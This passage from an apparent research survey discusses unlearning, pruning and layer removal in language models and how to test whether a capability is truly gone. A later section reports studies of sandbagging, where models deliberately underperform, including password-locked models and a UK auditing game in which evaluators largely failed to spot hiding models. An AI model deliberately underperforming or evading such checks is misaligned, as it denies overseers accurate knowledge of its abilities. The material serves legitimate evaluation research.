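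Developers would find more of this damage if they knew where to look. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict, before unlearning, which forget sets will harm other knowledge. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) instead compares a model's internal features before and after RMU. On three models, this predicted the side effects better than random guessing or a simple baseline. Models that handle pictures may need their own tests. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons might make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but does not test this.

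### Cutting a model down to one job

Unlearning removes one subject and is meant to leave the rest intact. A developer could instead try to keep only one skill. A programming assistant, for example, has little use for Roman history or virology. The resulting model would be smaller and cheaper to run, and might be safer.

The simplest approach is to train a small model on the one job and nothing else. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task to show how this can fail. The task is to compute parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input has 64 bits. Four simple skills each compute the parity of their own 4 bits, and one composite skill computes the parity of all 16 of those bits. A few extra bits indicate which skill to use, but the network has to learn which of the 64 bits matter.

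The parity of 16 bits is hard to learn gradually. Flipping any one of the bits reverses the answer, so a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that already has the simple skills, each the parity of 4 bits, can combine four of them to get the parity of all 16. If three of the four groups are odd, for example, the whole set is odd.

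Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five skills, and 27 of them learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone, and none of them learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they saw more of it than the first group, for which it was only a fifth of the training. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the composite skill less often and much more slowly.

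Withholding basic material can prevent a model from learning an advanced skill the developer wants. It isn't clear how often this happens outside artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

If a skill does need a broad education, the developer can train a general model and then cut it down. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To see whether it does, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity skills and tried to keep the composite skill from one family while removing the other's. They gave each neuron g a score,

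score(g) = | average loss with g − average loss without g |,

measured only on the skill they wanted to keep, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. This is called pruning. The wanted skill got worse quickly, but a little more training on it restored it. When they had pruned as far as they could and still restore the wanted skill, they could often restore part of the unwanted skill too. The overlap varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

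They separated the skills more cleanly by training the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty on every neuron in use. The penalty for one neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 therefore has a penalty of 5, but splitting those weights between two neurons gives a total penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. This favors concentrating a skill in few neurons and reducing the weights of the others to zero. In the network they examined closely, the researchers could then prune further without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

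### Pruning or distilling

The developer could instead distil the general model into a small new one, using only examples of the chosen job. Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation on handwritten digits, aiming to keep only the ability to recognise even ones. They started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, and required every small network to reach 97% accuracy. For a given size, pruning reached that accuracy with less data than distillation or training from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only heavy pruning reached it consistently.

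They got similar results with language models, using Python programs as the narrow task. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B and then retraining it on Python took much less data than distilling a new model from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They call this result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size.

A surprising result of this experiment suggests that Llama's Python ability isn't confined to particular neurons. After enough retraining, a model that had lost randomly chosen parts was as good at Python as one that had lost the parts with the lowest scores. If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons that the scores could identify, deleting parts at random should have done lasting harm.

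Pruning is efficient because it keeps much of the original network, but this is a disadvantage if the aim is to remove every ability outside a narrow task. Lee and colleagues' student models started from random weights and learned little of what had been suppressed in their teachers, whereas a pruned model starts with any abilities that remain in the weights it keeps. Michaud and colleagues tested their digit and Python models only on those narrow tasks, so nobody knows how much knowledge of virology, for example, remained in the pruned Llama.

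A more basic uncertainty is whether strong narrow models are possible. If a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate, task-specific mechanisms, a developer should be able to transfer only those needed for Python to a narrow model. If it comes mostly from a single general problem-solving method, the narrow model would need that method too, so it would either be weaker than the general model or keep much of what makes the general model capable of other things.

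### Removing whole layers

A language model's layers work in sequence, and each adds its result to the activation it received:

h_next = h + f(h),

where h is the incoming activation and f is the layer's own computation. Deleting a layer leaves out f(h) and passes h straight on. If f(h) was small, the next layer gets nearly the input it would have had anyway. This is one reason why models can survive losing entire layers.

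According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), earlier studies removed as many as 20–30% of a model's layers with little loss on simple measures, such as how well it predicts text. The paper used a harder test on two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B, which normally solve more problems when they can write out a longer chain of reasoning. Removing just two or three layers made them much worse, and giving them more room to reason no longer helped much. Making several attempts at a problem in parallel still helped somewhat.

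A small increase in a model's error rate can barely affect short answers but ruin long ones. Suppose the original model gets each step of its reasoning right 99.9% of the time, and the damaged one 99%. On one-step questions, the difference would be hard to notice. On a problem with 200 steps, the chance of getting every step right falls from 82% (0.999^200) to 13% (0.99^200). Real models can catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a test that needs only short answers can miss the damage.

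Retraining can restore part of the lost ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines how much is still missing after retraining when a developer has only one large graphics processor and no pre-training-scale data. The retraining used responses the model itself generated. Methods that recover more of the lost ability typically need billions of tokens, which is a lot for a developer who pruned the model to save money.

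### Graceful degradation and HAL

Allen Newell, who brought the word "ablation" into AI, pointed out that ablation experiments need a system that degrades gracefully, meaning it keeps working when a part is missing. Suppose a machine has ten parts and stops completely whenever one is absent. Removing each in turn gives ten scores of zero, which don't show what any of the parts does. If instead removing one part lowers the arithmetic score by 30 points and the spelling score by 1, and removing another lowers arithmetic by 1 and spelling by 30, the experimenter has learned something about what both parts do.

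A model that can only produce gibberish can't explain how to make a pathogen, but it can't explain how to bake bread either, so its failure isn't evidence that unlearning removed only the hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the unlearning method LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's grade for conversation from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. Yet the model still recognised the right answer to 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions, down from 65.5%.

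A network that adapts too well to losing parts is also hard to study. Michaud and colleagues' Llama model recovered equally well whether the removed parts were chosen carefully or at random, so researchers could learn little from its performance after retraining about what those parts had done.

HAL degrades very gracefully, as if its automatic functions could run without the higher ones built on them. The layer experiments partly match this, because some cuts broke long reasoning but barely changed scores on simpler tests. But the models use the same layers for both, and there is no sign that long reasoning has a separate set on top. It probably fails sooner because it needs so many steps in a row to go right.

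The order in which a model loses its abilities depends on what someone removes. HAL loses its reasoning before its oldest memories, but Merullo and colleagues' edited model kept its logical reasoning and lost most of its memorised text. Removing a feature that several skills share can also damage a routine skill along with an advanced one. If a spacecraft's air supply has to keep working while an astronaut dismantles the AI, the air supply would be safer on separate, ordinary software.

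## How can anyone tell that a capability is gone and not hidden?

A developer who tries to remove a skill from a model has to show that the skill is gone, which is harder than showing that it remains. If a model that supposedly lost its Welsh translates even one Welsh letter correctly, it can still translate Welsh. But if it fails on a hundred letters, the skill may be gone, or the model may still translate Welsh when prompted differently.

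A success only counts if luck can't explain it. Guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so one right answer means very little, and testers need a score clearly above 25%.

Repeated failures can show that a model rarely succeeds on the kind of request tested, but not that the capability is gone. Suppose a model fails on 300 requests drawn at random from a large pool. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so its success rate on that pool is probably below 1%. But the test doesn't show how the model would do on requests outside the pool, such as the same request with a worked example above it, or how it would do after a day of further training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that today's benchmarks can confirm that unlearning failed but can't certify that it succeeded.

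### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the testers do | What a failure by the model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Ask directly, usually in one fixed format | Most accidental disclosure to ordinary users |
| Varied prompts | Reword the request, change its format or language, try to get round refusals | Recovery with the prompts they tried |
| Reading activations | Look for the answer in the numbers inside the network | An answer that is easy to read at the points they examined |
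| Relearning test | Train the model a little further and ask again | Hiding that this kind and amount of training would undo |

The tests in the table run roughly from weakest to strongest. Prompting is a limited test because nobody can try every prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, where other researchers recovered information just by changing the format of the questions. RMU, which pushes activations towards a random target, withstood many automated attacks, but people who wrote their own prompts still got past it.

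To read activations, researchers usually train a probe, which is a small classifier. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network, a linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

and the researchers choose w and b so that the score separates, say, true statements from false ones. If the probe also works on statements it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the activations, whatever the model writes.

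In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model to stop it producing a planted secret, but a probe could still identify the secret perfectly from the model's activations. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same level, so the edits gave little or no protection. The speed alone is weak evidence that the secret was hidden rather than removed, because a model can learn one short secret quickly anyway, but the probe result supports the same conclusion. Fifty steps of training that didn't involve the secret failed to bring it back.

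A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a capability is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes did poorly on models treated with RMU, even though the right prompts could still extract the knowledge. Information can be in the weights without reaching the activations that the probe reads.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Even plain questions can give different results depending on their format. Fan and colleagues, who compared twelve unlearning methods, asked treated versions of a Llama model about hazardous biology in two formats. On multiple choice, the version treated with NPO scored 28% and the one treated with RMU scored 27%, so both seemed to be guessing. The models then wrote their own answers, and another model judged whether each contained the correct one. The original model's answers did 70% of the time, the NPO version's 2% and the RMU version's 16%.

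A model is unlikely to write out a correct answer by luck, so the RMU version evidently kept some knowledge that the multiple-choice test missed. The NPO version's 2% is harder to interpret because that model often produced nonsense.

With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the method that appeared to remove more depended on the test format. RMU left the lower score on multiple choice (32% against 36% for NPO), but NPO left the lower score on written answers (28% against 34% for RMU). The gaps are small, but a developer who used only one format could still pick the wrong method.

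### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests need a baseline model that never knew the material, and developers rarely have one. Retraining on the removed material also teaches it to the model again, so the tests may measure what the model just learned rather than what it had retained.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids both problems. They started from a definition of complete removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) If removal is complete, the treated weights would look the same in a world where the right answer was 1949, apart from the random variation between training runs. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Then the requirement is

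I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so they estimated the information that was left:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training set T and a test set V.
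4. Retrain the treated model on T.
5. Ask it about V.

Knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't help anyone work out when an unrelated earthquake happened. So if retraining a model on one set of facts, T, also improves its answers about an unrelated set, V, the answers about V must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only got the model to start giving them again.

They applied this to Llama 3 8B with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from events of the 20th century, from MMLU subjects with little in common, and from WMDP questions after removing those that overlapped. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each tuned to cost no more than 5% of the accuracy on retained material. They summed up the result as a recovery rate:

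recovery rate = (treated model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on everything the model had learned in pre-training. This rate counts lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates recovery. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means the treated model scored 53%. Guessing would give 25%, so the treated model recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance, which is still about four-fifths.

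Harsher unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates. Light further training also restored most of what RMU had removed from the model published by RMU's inventors. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a more informal account of the work, Roger concludes that these methods are much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

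The results were different for made-up birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove. RMU did badly again, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% is about what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts before removing them, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

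#### Objections to the test

A reader of Roger's account worried that the test might be too strict. Even if someone removed every trace of Harry Potter from a model, the removal might leave a gap so distinctive that a little retraining on the books would restore everything. Roger replied that if the information is that easy to recover, a malicious user could recover it too. The test's design also limits the problem, since the facts used for retraining (T) are supposed to be unrelated to the facts used for testing (V).

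The test can also be too lenient. Retraining on T works by undoing a general habit of withholding answers. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a model with facts hidden this way. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays and keep giving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the withheld birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the withheld birthdays back to 83%, so the test worked in this case, though the setup was artificial.

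The test's biggest limit is that it needs separate facts. Someone who practises writing a few programs gets better at writing others, so testers can't easily split programming into a T and a V. Roger thinks many skills depend on pieces of information that a developer could remove, such as the syntax of Python. It would still be harder to show that a model had lost a skill than to show that it had lost a date.

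### What later methods changed

The 88% figure applies to methods from 2024. The later editing methods CIR and RepSelect kept much more of their effect after a similar attack. Fan and colleagues found that several add-ons also helped. One, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, so that later training is less likely to undo the removal. A version of RMU with adversarial training inside the network, however, showed no consistent improvement.

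How durable a method looks depends heavily on the retraining. These are the scores of Fan and colleagues' two Qwen models on hazardous questions, where lower is better:

| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| On the removed material | 69% | 79% |
| On school maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| On judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| On judging whether film reviews are positive | 53% | 36% |

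Training the NPO model on school maths, which contains no virology, raised its score from 36% to 60%, so most of that knowledge must have been in the weights already. The RMU model barely changed after unrelated training but regained the capability when the researchers retrained it on the removed material. Its resistance to unrelated text may not be general, because in *Deep Ignorance* ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, which works much like RMU.

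Sometimes removed knowledge returns without any further training. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. When Fan and colleagues rounded an NPO-treated model to 4 bits per weight, its score on questions about removed books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. The same rounding made almost no difference for hazardous knowledge.

A relearning test can also give false comfort. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures

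change = accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning.

A small change after retraining could mean that the knowledge is gone. It could also mean that the unlearning did nothing, so there was nothing to regain, or that it damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer learn. The researchers retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points. To distinguish removal from collapse, they also measured how much each model's internal structure had changed, separately for the removed subject and for general text. A large change on general text is a sign of collapse. Larger changes on the removed subject went with more recovery (a correlation of 0.65), but 11 models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers don't present the measure as proof of removal.

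### Looking for the right weights

All these tests infer what is in the weights from how the model behaves. Checking whether an unlearning method changed the weights that hold the knowledge would be more direct, but in an ordinary model nobody knows which weights those are. A researcher could use a second method to locate the knowledge, but would learn only whether the two methods agree.

Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by planting personal details in weights they had chosen beforehand. They could then score how accurately each unlearning method targeted those weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set shows more sign of the unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. For example, if two planted weights changed by 3 and 5, and two others changed by 1 and 4, the planted weight changed more in three of the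 four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. A method that changed weights regardless of where the details were would score 0.5.

Boglioni and colleagues used whichever scoring rule suited each method best. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, which scored 0.515. A simple gradient method that was given the location to target scored 0.915. The models' answers alone showed almost no difference in forgetting between the two methods.

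They then retrained the models on other people's details and tried 200 times to extract each forgotten person's details. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the models couldn't have learned the answers from the retraining. The method that targeted the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. But SimNPO resisted extraction of phone and licence numbers just as well, so targeting the right weights isn't the only thing that matters.

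*LACUNA* is useful for choosing between methods. It can't show that a particular commercial model has lost its knowledge of virology, because no one knows where in the model that knowledge is stored, and it may be spread much more widely than the planted details were.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

So far, the hidden knowledge has been a by-product of incomplete removal. A model might also hide knowledge by doing badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Testers might not be able to tell a model that sandbags on virology from one that has lost its knowledge of virology.

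Researchers study this with password-locked models, which they train to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know the password, they can show that the ability is still there and then check whether someone without the password can discover the ability.

One idea for catching sandbagging comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A patient who has really forgotten will guess, so one who scores well below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, and a model that always picks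 option C scores about 25%, the same as one that is guessing. Shuffling the options can expose this habit, but a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), warns that a capable model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of an honest one.

Evaluators can also add random noise to the weights. Noise makes an ordinary model worse, but in a sandbagging model it might damage the mechanism that holds the model back before it damages the skill. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that noise raised the scores of sandbagging models in all 17 combinations of model and test. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute got a much weaker result with models that were better at hiding their capabilities.

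### The UK auditing exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams at the institute. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

| Model | What it really was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
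|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | Right | Wrong |
| Maple | Normal, but switched languages at random | Wrong | Right |
| Baobab | Normal, but overused double negatives | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yew | A small normal model, padded to look larger | Wrong | Wrong |

The blue team got one model right in the first round and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. After the first round, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew's mistakes were natural, but the blue team found them suspicious because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size.

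Deception probes did better than reading transcripts. They gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of such probes, which vary from model to model and carry over poorly to other kinds of deception.

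Taylor and colleagues tried weight noise after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 4% above it on tasks where it wasn't. The best of many noisy runs will tend to beat the normal score by luck, and the gap between the two averages was too small and uneven to show that any particular model was sandbagging.

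The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct demonstration of the task. This fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks and only learned afterwards that it would have worked. But the training also improved some normal models, such as Baobab, which gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test. Oak gained about 35 points on hacking, while the password unlocked only 13, so the demonstration must have done more than lift the restriction.

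Bringing out a hidden skill was therefore easier than proving that a model had been hiding it. Bringing out the skill also matters more to someone checking a removal, because if one demonstration makes a model competent, the developer has a problem whether or not the model hid the skill deliberately. But training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking, so testers who want to rule out a dangerous skill need correct examples of that skill.

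The game's rules required the red team's normal models to score no more than five percentage points below the models they came from on any test in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that they wouldn't have needed this rule if there were a reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability.

They also caution that the positive result may not generalize. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for holding back, which might perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

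Roger describes a worse case, in which a model hides knowledge behind a password and also resists retraining. Testers would miss the knowledge, but anyone with the password could retrieve it. He doubts that a model can strongly resist retraining by an attacker who has its weights. If it could, a relearning test that recovered nothing would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### What stronger assurance would need

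Evidence about how the developer made the model can fill some of the gap. The most basic evidence is a record of which documents went into training, what the filter removed, and what every later stage of training added. The record has to go back to random weights, because a model built on an earlier one, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, can retain what the earlier model learned. Fan and colleagues also recommend keeping auditable records of any unlearning. Records are only as reliable as their labels, and an outsider needs some way to check that they are complete. Records also can't show what a model has worked out for itself, as Claude Opus 5 presumably did with much of its hacking.

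Developers could learn more by training a reference model in the same way but without the unwanted material, then running the same tests on both models, including relearning tests. The reference model's results would show how a model performs if it never learned the material, the missing baseline. *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that retraining a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. A pair of smaller models would be cheaper to train but might not behave like the large one.

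The reference model must also be free of the capability being tested. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that even models retrained without the forgotten material could largely recover it, because the retraining had started from a pretrained model that already had the relevant features. In the same experiments, some unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten material to 0%, but the material could still be fully restored.

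The evidence from comparing the two models is also lopsided, though less so. If TOFU's statistical test finds no clear difference between an unlearned model and a reference model, a test with more or different questions might still find one.

A formal guarantee would prove something about the unlearning procedure itself. Kang and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures how well a method worked, from verification, which aims to certify the result within stated bounds. The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning sets such a bound by limiting the chance of producing a model in any set S to roughly e^ε times the chance that retraining would produce one.

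S can be any set of models. Let S be all the models that someone could turn into a competent virologist with a day of further training. Suppose retraining without the data would produce such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ close to 0, unlearning would produce one at most 1.1% of the time (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105). The same bound would hold for a week of training, or for an attack that nobody has invented yet, which no list of tests can cover. But ε has to be small, because with ε = 5 the multiplier is 148 and the bound is above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound must also apply to the weights and not just the outputs, as the example of the bilingual model that kept its Korean shows.

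For large language models, this guarantee is still mostly an aspiration. Kang and colleagues mention a certified method from the University of California, Riverside that works without the original training data, but they conclude that robust, verifiable unlearning is still unsolved and that there is no widely accepted standard for measuring it. The definition also covers only listed training examples, so to guarantee the removal of a whole skill, such as Welsh, the developer would have to list every document that taught it.

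## Can the reduced model be trusted with the tasks it keeps?

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer patients' questions about appointments and medicines, and the developer has removed hazardous virology from it. Even if the removal worked, the hospital needs to know four more things before it relies on the model:

- Does it still answer questions about medicines well?
- Does it admit it when it no longer knows something?
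- Does it still refuse the requests it used to refuse?
- Does it cope with unusual messages, such as one that happens to mention a virus?

A model can do well on any of these and badly on the others, so the hospital has to test each separately.

### Doing the task well

The best evidence that a reduced model can be trusted with a task is a test of that task, with answers as long as those needed in actual use, because general benchmarks can miss losses in subjects close to the removed one and in written answers.

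Some cuts do little damage of this kind. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that models use to write harmful answers. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on such answers, which estimates how the loss would change if that weight were zero. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. This removed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

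The treated models produced far less harmful material, even when the researchers disabled their refusals or wrote the opening of the answer for them. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly held up. The largest drop was in following instructions, because the models refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance. A hospital model that refuses to discuss a medicine fails at its task even if it has kept the relevant knowledge. The researchers also couldn't use the same method to separate factual knowledge from the models' other abilities.

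### Knowing what it no longer knows

Unlearned models often don't indicate that they lack the removed knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology. One example concerns Vioxx, a painkiller taken off the market because of its heart risks. After RMU, the model made up a description of the drug, and after NPO it repeated meaningless tokens, both of which are worse for a patient than "I don't know".

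The researchers counted how often each model declined to answer or admitted uncertainty, then asked again to see whether it stuck to that:

| Version of the model | Declined when asked | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then training to reply "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa (the team's own method) | 60.86% | 45.42% |

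The original model knew many of the answers, so it had less reason to decline. RMU removed much of that knowledge, yet the model declined less often than before. Training it to reply "I don't know" helped, but it abandoned about three-fifths of those replies after a mild follow-up question. After similar training without RMU, the model said it didn't know but still picked many of the right answers on a multiple-choice test.

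ReVa replaces RMU's random target with the pattern of activations that appears when the model declines to answer. Gu and colleagues found this pattern using 20 prompts, and training took about six minutes. The method seems to work fairly well, but it ties refusal to a subject and doesn't give the model a way to check what it knows, so the model might also decline biology questions it could still answer. The team tested forgetting only on WMDP and didn't study in depth whether the result survives retraining.

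Multiple-choice tests of honesty can mislead too. When researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models treated with NPO and similar methods chose it very often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when the researchers replaced it with "I like the weather in California". When the options were shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the weather option 17.65% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had apparently learned to avoid the first four positions rather than to recognise when they didn't know the answer.

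The model may invent answers because unlearning removes the facts about Vioxx but leaves an internal signal that the name is familiar. This is a guess based on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which didn't test unlearning. The paper found patterns in a model's activations that track whether it recognises a name. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made Google's Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, while strengthening the "known" pattern could make a model invent an answer.

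*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats refusal as a sign that unlearning has worked, on the grounds that a well-trained model will say so when it lacks an answer. The models that learned to say "I don't know" while keeping the knowledge show why refusal isn't enough on its own. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, set a stricter standard, which they call honest ignorance:

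1. When forced to choose, the model shows no preference for the right answer, and doesn't avoid it either.
2. It admits ignorance about forgotten material, and only about that.
3. It performs as well as before on everything else.

Their method trains for forgetting and for honesty separately. If the forgotten answer is "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", the forgetting part makes only the words "Jasper Norwood" less likely. For the honesty part, the researchers instruct a frozen copy of the original model to treat the information as unavailable, and train the other model to imitate its replies. The frozen copy still retains the name and tends to complete it once "Jasper" has appeared, so the researchers block the name's tokens.

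They tested this on three models that handle both images and text, using invented people. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the method scored the maximum of 5.00 on two measures of how well the model admitted ignorance, while the best earlier method scored just over 2. Accuracy on questions about the forgotten people fell from 49.17% to 1.67%. That is suspiciously low, because a model with no knowledge would sometimes guess correctly. Unless the test counted refusals as wrong answers, the model may be avoiding the right answer, which the first condition rules out. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on a second test of forgetting fell only from 60.83% to 40%, so some of the knowledge probably remained.

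### Behaving as before

Unlearning can change how a model treats requests on other subjects. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, wanted models to stop refusing requests on one subject, as a developer might for a specialised product. They collected refusals from two open models and used NPO to make those refusals less likely. One experiment targeted "safety", a category of harmful requests, and these were the refusal rates before and after:

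| Requests | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94% → 37% | 98% → 18% |
| Cybersecurity | 67% → 10% | 93% → 13% |
| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% | 100% → 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% → 96.5% | 100% → 71% |

MMLU scores fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen, partly because the researchers chose versions of the models whose scores on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. But a developer would probably choose the same way, and so would miss the change in refusals.

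Targeting cybersecurity did less damage elsewhere, though Mistral's refusals on safety still fell from 94% to 64%. The team repaired some of the damage by adding refusals from the other subjects to the retain set. In the safety experiment, this fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but raised those on bias only to 56.5%.

The researchers removed refusal here, not knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that refusals on different subjects depend on shared parts of the network, but it doesn't show that removing knowledge of virology would make a hospital's model biased. "Misalignment" is also a strong word for this result, since the models refused less often but the researchers didn't test whether they misbehaved without being asked.

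Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to change them. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside found this in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. An image encoder with 24 layers turns the picture into activations, and a language model reads these along with the user's text. Skipping the encoder's later layers saves computing power. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, and stopped the encoder at each layer in turn. They then retrained the language model to refuse when it received output from these earlier layers:

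| Encoder stopped at | Accuracy on ordinary picture questions | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 17–24 | 74% | 48.5% | 21% |
| Layers 9–16 | 47% | 70% | 47.5% |
| Layers 1–8 | 25% | 75% | 45% |

In TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting*, the senior author, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, says that some of the skipped layers "turn out to be essential for preventing unsafe outputs". Those layers only process the picture and don't store the refusals themselves. According to the paper, the language model learned to refuse using output from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Output from any other layer is unfamiliar to the model, and the safety training didn't cover it.

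TechRadar also overstated the result when it reported that the model "consistently refused" to give unsafe answers after retraining. On another test set, retraining reduced the average share of harmful answers from 51% to 10.5%. But with the earliest layers in the table, 45% of answers were still harmful.

The 75% figure also needs some caution, because the program that judged the answers counted a bare claim to be able to make a bomb as harmful, even though such a claim would help nobody. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the model's greater willingness to help with harmful requests, rather than greater ability to do so.

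### Why a weaker model isn't a better-behaved one

For a given kind of harmful request, the chance that the model gives someone useful help is

P(help) = P(the model complies) × P(the answer is usable, if it complies).

Removing a capability makes a model less able to give usable answers on one subject. It doesn't necessarily lower the model's compliance rate, and may raise it. Mistral's refusal rate on bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, so its compliance rate rose from 3.5% to 60.5%, about 17 times as high. To cancel this out, the model would have to become about 17 times less likely to give a usable answer when it complies, but its general ability hardly changed.

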